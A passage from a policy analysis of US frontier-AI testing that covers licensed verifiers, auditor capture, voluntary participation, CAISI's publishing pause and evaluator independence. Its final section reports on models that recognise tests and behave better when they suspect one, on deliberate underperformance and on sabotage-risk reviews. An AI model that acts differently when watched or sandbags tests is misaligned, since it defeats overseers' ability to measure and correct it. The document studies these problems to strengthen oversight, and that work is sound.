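| Who sees the results | Sponsoring agency and NSA | No duty to show the state | Commerce and the developer, with a redacted public copy | The maker and the certifying agencies |
| Who decides | NSA director | The developer | The developer, unless Commerce steps in | NIST and its Canadian partner |

### What happened to financial auditors

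In three of the four columns, the company being tested chooses and pays the tester. Financial auditing has worked this way for about a century, and its best-known failure is the audit of Enron.

Enron, an energy company, kept large debts off its books by placing them in partnerships that it controlled in practice. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron. Weeks later, after Enron complained about an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, the firm removed him from work on Enron. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

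The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office and the partners who ran the account. An IVO could easily depend more on a single client. If it had six clients of equal size, each would provide about 17% of its income.

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American auditors mostly policed themselves by reviewing one another's work. The act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects completed audits and can fine or expel firms. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy. The act also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. The lead partner on an audit must hand over after five years.

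Companies still pay their auditors, but auditors now have to satisfy inspectors as well as clients, with mixed results. The board's inspectors found that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the average audit is probably better, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, those rates are high after two decades of inspection. Inspection plans have also leaked. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, with help from staff who had worked at the board. Secret AI tests face a similar risk, because developers are likely to recruit the people who write them.

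The FRONTIER Act copies several of these remedies. Commerce could order a repeat assessment to check an IVO's findings, and would have to revoke the licence of one that had lost its independence. But the bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries that they caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few firms would take on the work, because one mistake could cost them billions. With it, the main threat to an IVO is losing its licence. The bill would let an IVO keep its licence after a model fails if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. IVOs would so have a reason to list every weakness they could think of, which might make the serious ones harder to notice.

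*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen. An auditor who arrives in June can check what a model did in February only if the company kept logs at the time.

### Auditing without a settled standard

The comparison with accounting does not hold for what the auditor checks. Accountants have detailed rules on when a company may count a sale as revenue, and two competent auditors reviewing the same contracts should usually agree. Enron's auditor failed even with such rules, but investigators could use them to show where the accounts were wrong.

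The FRONTIER Act asks an IVO whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose two IVOs assess a model with expected benefits of $500 million a year, and both think a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The first puts the yearly chance of one at 1 in 10,000, and the second at 1 in 100:

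- First IVO: $100 billion × 0.0001 = $10 million, so the model passes.
- Second IVO: $100 billion × 0.01 = $1 billion, so the model fails.

Neither IVO has broken a rule, and no inspector could prove either wrong with the evidence available today. A developer that chooses its own IVO would prefer the first.

The bill would also make a wider group of large developers hire a third party each year to check whether they had followed their own published safety plans. The analogy with financial auditing works better for this narrower task, because a third party can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, much as a financial auditor checks invoices. But a company with a vague plan will find it easy to comply. Governments could start with this kind of audit while setting minimum contents for the plans. The bill also tells the under secretary to set those minimums.

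### Delay, capture and tests that age

Putting another organisation between developers and officials adds time. Liu concedes this but thinks the added credibility is worth the delay. However, the order's window is only 30 days, and earlier schemes have often taken far longer. FedRAMP approvals often took a year or more before the government began to overhaul the process in 2025, and makers of encryption products have at times waited more than a year for NIST to review a laboratory's report.

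Much of that delay comes from making a product wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by having an IVO assess the company continuously, so a developer could release a model between reports. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the under secretary would have 180 days to write most of the rules, with no authorised budget or special hiring powers. Unless Congress added both, the first licences would probably be late, or the checks behind them would not be thorough.

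Capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they were meant to restrain, is harder to deal with. OpenAI has endorsed the act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), and California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Both facts are weak evidence of capture, since OpenAI may prefer one federal rule to many state ones, and it would be foolish to write testing rules without engineers. The federal bill reduces the risk that large companies will use the rules against small ones, because its heaviest duties fall only on the largest. Other companies still see the bill as a burden, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

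Capture is more likely to come through developers' choice of verifier. Fathom expects competing IVOs to sharpen their methods, but they could also compete by going easy on clients. A scheme could prevent this by charging every developer a fee and having the government assign the IVOs. Liu's design is similar, but the Defense Department pays. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act assigns verifiers.

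Tests also go out of date within months, and replacing them is expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp received a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test once it became public.

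Supporters of licensing reply that the law should not specify the tests at all. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into statute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Under the bill, an applicant must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology, and Commerce must revoke its licence if those methods become obsolete.

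That is a good answer for the tests, but revoking a licence is slow, and an IVO could use an outdated benchmark for a year before anyone acted. A licence could instead require the IVO to replace any hacking test on which the leading models score above, say, 90%. The bill's coverage rule could also become outdated, because the under secretary may raise its threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it.

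## Whether a voluntary scheme reaches the developers that matter

Testers cannot evaluate a model if its American developer keeps the weights private and does not hand it over. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that Executive Order 14409 could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Whether that is a serious problem depends on who has joined so far, how well companies have kept earlier promises, and how free they are in practice to refuse.

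### Who has joined

The table shows what was publicly known about eight American developers on 6 December 2026.

| Developer | Testing agreement with the government centre | August 2026 cyber tests | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Commented on the draft, attended the briefing | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Commented on the draft, attended the briefing | Yes |
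| Google | Yes, since May 2026 | Commented on the draft, attended the briefing | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Yes, since May 2026 | Unknown | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, since May 2026 | Attended the briefing | No |
| Meta | None by 23 June 2026, unknown since | Attended the briefing | Yes |
| Nvidia | None announced | Attended the briefing | Yes |
| Amazon | None announced | Unknown | No |

The middle column is the least certain, because it relies on accounts of the 4 August briefing by Forlini and in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the proposed procedure. Agreeing to it is a much smaller step than handing over an unreleased model, and neither the companies nor the government has said which models, if any, have gone through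 the procedure.

According to Rugaber and colleagues, six people signed the accord for the companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the same White House lunch, but that their companies did not sign. No later signatory is known. The deadlines the White House published in December applied to the same six companies.

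In June, the government was pressing Meta to accept testing. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026), citing The New York Times, called Meta the only major American developer without an agreement. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Three months later, Zuckerberg drafted the accord. According to Stan, he got the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and circulated a draft before the lunch. The accord lets a company choose its own auditor and sets no penalty for failing to hire one. Zuckerberg may simply have wanted a text that the whole industry could sign, which is how he described it. Still, signing the accord is weak evidence that a company would accept a test it did not control.

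Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear in all three columns, and they have the strongest publicly available models. That is good evidence for the voluntary approach, because most of the present danger from new American models probably comes from them. The approach does less well with the developers further down the table. Neither Amazon nor Nvidia had an announced agreement either, so the New York Times evidently did not count them as major developers. Both companies release models that anyone can download, so if one of them catches up with the leaders, testers may not see its model before the public does.

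### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

Companies' record on the July 2023 commitments to the Biden White House (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards*, 2023) is the best guide to how they may treat the accord. The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

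Jennifer Wang and colleagues assessed all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on public evidence that it had done what the rubric described. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the five that disclosed something must have averaged about 54%.

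These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a great deal from what they did. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets a zero, and one that describes a mediocre programme in detail gets some credit. The problem is worst for weight security, because companies have good reason not to tell thieves how they guard their models. The study therefore shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, two years after the first of them signed, but not that the companies broke the other half. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

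Vague wording also makes a broken promise hard to prove. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about their safety work, including the role of outsiders. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its pledge. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and had described the early version as experimental. The pledge did not settle whether an experimental version counted as a release.

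The accord has a similar weakness, although the December deadlines help. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has announced its roadmap for technical controls. They may not be able to check whether it has hired an auditor, because a company could meet that commitment, as Stan lists it, without naming the firm.

### How voluntary the scheme is

The government has put pressure on several companies, and in one case it went further and gave an order.

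Reuters reported that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security. The Congressional Research Service was probably referring to this order when its July briefing for lawmakers mentioned the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced hacking skills. The briefing gave no details, and it mentioned only one model, while Reuters mentioned several.

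If they describe the same order, it was narrower than the Congressional Research Service's phrase suggests, because Americans could keep using the models. It was still a serious restriction for a company with customers worldwide. Reuters does not name the law the government relied on. Export controls are one possibility, since American rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States.

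The no-licensing clause in the order that President Trump signed on 2 June applies only to the order's testing section. The clause, which the law firm Ropes & Gray quotes in full, begins "Nothing in this section". It stops officials from reading a licensing power into that section but leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. The government can therefore run a voluntary testing scheme and still restrict a model under those laws.

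Anthropic had been under a voluntary testing agreement since 2024, but this did not protect it from the June order. There is no public evidence that government tests prompted the order. Even so, companies might reasonably conclude that showing officials a dangerous ability gives those officials grounds to act against them, and that worry could make them less open with testers.

Meta's case was milder. The government made its request in confidential emails, which four people described to The New York Times, and Meta still had not signed seven weeks after the May agreements. OpenAI complied faster that month when officials asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

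City AM reported in September that American officials had also asked companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. That might explain why the institute was reportedly not going to get OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models that month. This is one newspaper's account, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, though, the American government can disrupt a voluntary arrangement between its companies and an ally without passing a law.

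Microsoft and Amazon, however, declined to sign a pact that the president was promoting in person, and neither has suffered any known penalty. Testing is legally voluntary, but in practice a company's freedom to refuse seems to depend on how worried officials are about its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have the least freedom, which is roughly what one would want from a testing scheme, but officials are using their discretion where a written rule could work.

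That makes the pressure hard to predict. OpenAI and Anthropic were both frustrated by what they saw as an inconsistent approach to safety reviews, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats made a similar complaint on the day of the August briefing. Informal dealings also favour companies with good access to officials, which smaller developers are unlikely to have. In late July, for example, Sam Altman visited the White House to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models, according to Rozen.

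Courts and customers could also press developers to take part. Ropes & Gray advises clients that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become "de facto standards of care". In a negligence case, the standard of care is what a reasonably careful company would have done. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital, and the hospital sued, its lawyers would ask why the developer had not submitted the model for testing when every rival had submitted theirs. Such a case could eventually persuade reluctant companies to join, but only after someone had been harmed and a court had ruled.

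### The case for compulsory testing

A legal duty to take part in testing would reach developers that can ignore a request. It would also remove a disadvantage for those that cooperate. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, each model is expected to earn $10 million a day, and a government review would delay either release by 20 days. A company that volunteers alone gives up $200 million and lets its rival reach customers first. If both have to take part, both are delayed, but neither falls behind the other. This argument is weaker if the review runs alongside the company's own checks and causes no delay.

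Several proposals in Congress include some compulsory testing, although they aim at different things.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the most direct proposal to require testing. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and supply information about their models on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A company earning $10 million a day from the model could afford the minimum penalty, so officials would probably have to seek a larger one.

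The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers pay for regular assessments by licensed private verifiers. It would depend much less on government testers, but OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer decide how much an outsider may see.

The Congressional Research Service also points to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, which would require evaluations before deployment. The bill mainly addresses discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It could cover a hiring tool from a small software firm and do little about a frontier model's ability to hack. Mandatory testing laws can differ widely in what they cover, and a law of this kind can still leave out the developers in the table.

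Another proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, includes security testing of frontier models. According to Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, it stalled in the House over its offer of a light federal framework in exchange for a three-year moratorium on conflicting state laws. Enterprise DNA is not a strong source on Congress, but the obstacle is familiar, since some states do not want to give up laws they have already passed.

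All of these proposals have little time left, because the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Europe's powers since August 2026

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

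It can now demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. The Next Web reported in August that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers test their own models and decide when to release them, though the Commission can step in if it doubts the testing or sees a serious risk. The act shows that governments can require testing without licensing each release. American debates often treat compulsory testing as if it meant government approval before every release, as with a new medicine.

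Companies can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the act.

The summer's break-ins may become the first real test of these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over them as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing, so the Commission cannot act on it. If they are right, even a compulsory law with large fines would miss the most serious incidents of 2026. It is also doubtful that the act covers models a company uses only in-house in America, because most of its duties depend on the company offering something in Europe.

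### The reply to compulsion

Opponents of compulsory testing say that it would slow releases and lock poor tests into law. How much it would slow releases depends on the design. If every model needed a pass before release, a small testing centre could cause long delays. For example, if 60 models a year needed a pass and the centre could examine only 30 properly, half would have to wait or get a superficial test. Requiring developers to give testers access, but not to wait for their verdict, would avoid most of that delay, but a failed test could not stop a dangerous release.

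There is good evidence for the concern about weak tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to measure its abilities well, so a law that had named those tests would soon have required developers to collect scores of little use to officials. Congress could avoid this by leaving the choice of tests to an agency or, as in the FRONTIER Act, to licensed verifiers. The concern is therefore a fairly weak objection to the main bills, though a strong one to a statute that lists benchmarks.

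A better argument for staying voluntary is that companies may share more with the government by choice than a law would require, as OpenAI and Anthropic perhaps did when they opened their classifiers and training data to government researchers in 2025. A company under a legal duty may hand over only the minimum. Participating companies already face what the Congressional Research Service calls "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results", and they would answer more cautiously if the answers could lead to a fine. But companies could also become more cautious under the present scheme if more of them receive orders like Anthropic's.

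Making testing mandatory would also solve only part of the coverage problem. The Congressional Research Service lists three possible gaps in the order: companies may decline, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. A mandatory 30-day hacking test could still have the last two.

### Participation data that would settle the matter

The number of evaluations the government has done can't show whether a voluntary scheme works, because it lacks a denominator. The useful figure is:

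coverage = frontier models tested before release ÷ all frontier models released

Suppose American developers released 30 frontier models in a year and outsiders tested 27 of them in time. Coverage would be 90%, and it would be hard to justify a new law on the basis of participation alone. If outsiders tested only 15, all from two companies, the case for a law would be much stronger. Even 90% could mislead if the three missing models were the best at hacking, so the count should be broken down by developer and capability.

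NIST could publish most of this without revealing secret tests or a company's weaknesses. For each major release, it would need to state whether the developer offered the model for testing, how many days testers had before release, and whether they got a version without safeguards. It should also record requests that the developer refused, since a company can take part every time and still withhold the version that testers need. Models that companies use only in-house would need a separate count, probably by auditors, because outsiders cannot see how many exist.

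A year of such figures would be enough to start with. If every developer near the frontier, including those that officials had not pressured, offered its best models in time for useful tests, supporters of the voluntary approach would have the better case. If one of these developers repeatedly released models untested, or took part only after threats, Congress would have a good reason to require testing.

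## Independence, secrecy and access compared

Even if every developer took part, the public would learn only what testers could see and were allowed to report. Whoever hires a tester can forbid it to publish an alarming result. A tester that is allowed to publish may still soften a result to keep its access to the next model.

The table compares three kinds of tester as of early December 2026. The government column describes CAISSI. The private evaluator column covers METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which developers have given access on partly published terms. The last column covers the outside auditors that the accord's six signatories must hire by the end of December. Much of that column is uncertain because the accord leaves most terms to private contracts.

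| | Government testers | Private evaluators | Company-hired auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | The government, but developers choose whether to submit a model | The developer invites them | The company |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Mainly donors, with free computing from developers | Probably the company |
| What they may see | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced | Anything from a handful of models to employee-like access | No rule |
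| How long they get | No published minimum | Six weeks to four months at OpenAI, no announced end for METR at Anthropic | No rule |
| What they may publish | Whatever officials allow | Their own conclusions, minus confidential details | No rule, but the board committee gets the report |
| Who can block publication | The Commerce Department and the White House | Anthropic can redact but not veto; OpenAI can redact, delay and bar some results | The company, unless the contract prevents it |
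| What follows from a bad result | The developer decides on fixes; officials can warn others or use other legal powers | The developer decides on fixes, perhaps under public pressure | The board committee is supposed to make sure of a fix |

A developer can refuse any of these testers, so the first row matters less than it seems to. The testers differ most on money and publication.

### Money and management at CAISSI

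CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported on 8 November in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That does not pay for much frontier testing. At the prices EquiStamp's chief executive quoted, 20 unpublished software flaws for a single hacking benchmark would cost between a tenth and a fifth of CAISSI's annual budget. Mingyan Liu's plan for federal research centres sets aside at least twice that budget each year for the secret hacking tests alone.

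The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, who held the post for four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Chris Fall had succeeded him by 5 May, when the centre announced its new testing agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

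Two former government officials told the AP that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited them both to help manage the centre about six months before, according to the same report.

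These accounts rely on unnamed officials, and neither gives an example of the White House changing a test result. Critics fear that the White House could do so, and that the centre might tone down its findings to please the technology industry. The best evidence for their concern is that Cairncross had already helped to stop the centre from publishing.

### The reported stop on publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which named Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

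Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June asking them to let the centre publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The AP dates Congress's questions about the halt in publishing to August, and reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". However, NIST lists several of the centre's publications from after June.

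| Date in 2026 | Publication or report | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause | |
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July | Joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 | Chinese model |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability | Chinese model |
| 16 October | Practices for handling incidents during training and testing | Guidance |
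| 8 November | The AP reports that publishing has stopped | |
| 24 November | Draft on measuring uplift | Guidance |

The centre kept publishing at least some work, or stopped only briefly. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 38 days after the Journal's story. By the time the AP story appeared, the centre had published three assessments of Chinese models and a set of guidelines.

The most likely explanation is that the pause came to apply only to American models. This is consistent with the AP's report that Congress had asked about reports on "certain AI systems". NIST's list has no reports on American models from after the government finished its testing framework in August, though one might expect some if officials had instead lifted the whole pause in July.

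The pause may also have changed less than news stories suggest. NIST's list has no full assessment of an American model from the 17 months before the pause either. The last such assessments were the joint tests with Britain in late 2024. After that, the centre mostly tested American models for their developers and the government, and Chinese models for the public.

Confidentiality is a reasonable explanation for some of this. Developers lend CAISI unreleased models on confidential terms, whereas it can download a Chinese open-weight model and owes the developer nothing. But those terms need not prevent it from publishing scores for American models that are already on sale. CAISI publishes such scores mainly when it compares a Chinese model with American ones. In the UK AISI / CAISI report on Kimi K3, the best American models ran code of their choice on the target for an average of 20 of 41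 software flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The text does not name the American models, so a hospital choosing between them could not tell from it which is more dangerous if misused.

Publishing mainly about foreign models also makes the centre look like a promoter of American ones. When it published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. The tests may have been sound, but foreign readers would have more reason to trust the centre if it published equally detailed reports on American models' faults.

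### What the centre could gain from the White House

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leadership needed to move closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The official has a point. Gizmodo reported that some in the administration thought Executive Order 14409 gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Transformer argues that American model testing has little influence over real outcomes. If the centre finds that a model can break into hospital networks, the warning is more useful to people who can act on it that day.

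Others told the AP that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. That is plausible, but the only budget figure in the November story was still $10 million. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

CAISSI could gain influence without giving up its freedom to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and answers to ministers, yet it published an account of its own test agents attacking real people and organisations. The White House could let CAISSI publish a short report on each major American model within, say, 60 days of release. Officials would still get the full results first, and the public report could leave out secrets and state whether the omissions affected its conclusions.

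The AP compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside and shares the data with the public. That agency buys most of its test cars from dealers, so it does not need the manufacturer's permission. CAISI could test released American models as a paying customer. The models' safeguards would be on, making dangerous abilities harder to measure, but CAISI could still find out how easily users get past those safeguards.

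The centre would also need protection from politics. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A fixed rule for publishing reports would help by preventing officials from releasing only those that hurt a company they disliked. The Brennan Center argues more broadly in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI.

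### Donors and former colleagues

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors supply most of its money. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a programme that pools large charitable gifts.

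Apollo Research also started with charitable grants, including some from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Transluce depends on donors too. Irregular is a business that raised $80 million from investors in 2025, and its customers include leading AI developers.

Donor funding gives an evaluator some independence from the companies it tests, but donors can have ties to those companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The auditing institute AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. These ties do not show that anyone has influenced a result, and an employee might well donate because they want their own company to face tougher checks.

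Staff ties are just as common. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI and later led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. The same small group of specialists moves between developers, evaluators and government, so government testing does not avoid this problem.

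Excluding everyone with such a background would leave few people who know how to test a frontier model. It would be more practical to make evaluators' staff wait before joining a company they have assessed. California's lawmakers considered a 12-month wait for AI auditors but left it out of the final law. Evaluators could adopt a waiting period voluntarily, and publish their staff's past employment and any shares the staff hold in developers.

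Auditors hired under the accord will probably have the most direct financial conflict of interest, because the company that pays them can replace them. Their contracts could reduce this conflict. For example, a company could commit to a fee for three years, let only the board committee dismiss the auditor, and give the auditor the right to publish a summary. With those terms, a paid auditor might be more independent than an unpaid evaluator whose access ends in six weeks.

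### Dependence on access

METR depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. It lists 15 risk assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and it did 12 of them in partnership with one or both companies. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download, and had no company involvement. CAISI is in much the same position.

A developer can weaken an evaluator's work by providing a model late. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR was concerned in 2025 about having less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI rejected suggestions that it was compromising on safety.

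A short test usually makes a model look safer than it is. If a tester needs three weeks to build the tools that let a model complete a long hacking task, but has only one week, the model fails and scores low. Testers can warn readers about this in their report, as METR did, but they cannot say how high the score would have been with enough time.

Public criticism has not ended METR's access so far. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also criticised Anthropic's risk reports, and in October Anthropic gave METR's team broader access. That is encouraging, although outsiders cannot see any criticism that METR decided not to make.

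Working with several developers at once makes an evaluator a little less dependent on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and the risk of such agents starting to run without permission. If one of the four had withdrawn, METR could still have published a report on the others, and readers would probably have asked about the missing company.

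### The evaluators' own safeguards

METR has other ways to make outside pressure visible. In early 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy and later a revised one. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions, from 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on how they differed. METR says it did the same for its review of the risks from automated research.

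Publishing both versions of a review lets readers see whether a criticism disappeared because the company answered it or because the reviewer backed down. Suppose a reviewer writes in February that a company's evidence for a claim is weak, and in March that it is adequate. The change makes sense if the company added an experiment in between, but if the evidence stayed the same, readers have reason to ask why the assessment changed.

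METR also comments on what a company has kept from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the redactions and judges whether the evidence is adequate. The report on the four companies states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Apollo and Transluce have negotiated similar rights at OpenAI.

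METR's reporting practices are better than any CAISI has published for its own reports. When CAISI leaves out a result, readers cannot tell whether the result was secret or merely embarrassing. CAISI could adopt most of METR's practices without revealing secrets.

The evaluators' safeguards work only if the evaluators get access and publish something. The safeguards would not help if a developer refused access from the start, or if an evaluator avoided a sensitive question because it hoped to be invited the following year.

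### Models that recognise a test

A well-funded tester that is fully free to publish can still get the wrong answer if a model behaves differently during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its behaviour, in 96% of cases.

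The figure does not mean that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently. An office worker may suspect that a strange email is a security drill and still handle it as they would a real attack. But if suspicion does change a model's behaviour, the error in the test result can be large.

Suppose a model breaks its developer's rules in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real, but in only 0.5% of those it suspects are tests. It suspects 96% of the tester's tasks and 10% of customers' tasks. The overall rates are:

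- **In testing:** 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.68%
- **In use:** 0.10 × 0.5% + 0.90 × 5% = 4.55%

The tester would underestimate the problem almost sevenfold. Running more of the same tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the underestimate. The tester could count only the tasks that raised no suspicion, but that would leave just 40 of 1,000 tasks, with about two violations among them. Those 40 might also be unusual in other ways.

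Whether a model recognises a test matters less when the tester is measuring skill, because recognising the test does not give the model the ability to break into a test network. The model could do badly on purpose, and testers do look for that, but recognition is a bigger problem for testers who study deception and obedience. Much of Apollo's work and some of the British institute's is of this kind.

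Models also mistake real situations for tests. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed last summer, its models too readily assumed that real computers were part of a simulation. A model that often suspects it is being tested could therefore be careless when its actions have real consequences.

Testers have several ways to reduce the problem, and most of them require deep access:

- They can build tests from records of real work, so that the tasks look less artificial. The developer holds those records.
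- They can find the activity inside a model that goes with suspecting a test, and suppress it. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders need the model's weights, or the developer's help, to do the same.
- They can skip the test and examine what the model has already done inside the company. This requires monitoring records.

METR at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI are better placed to use these methods than a tester who can only send a model questions. CAISI could use them too if developers gave it the same access, and it can already use the second method on any open-weight model.

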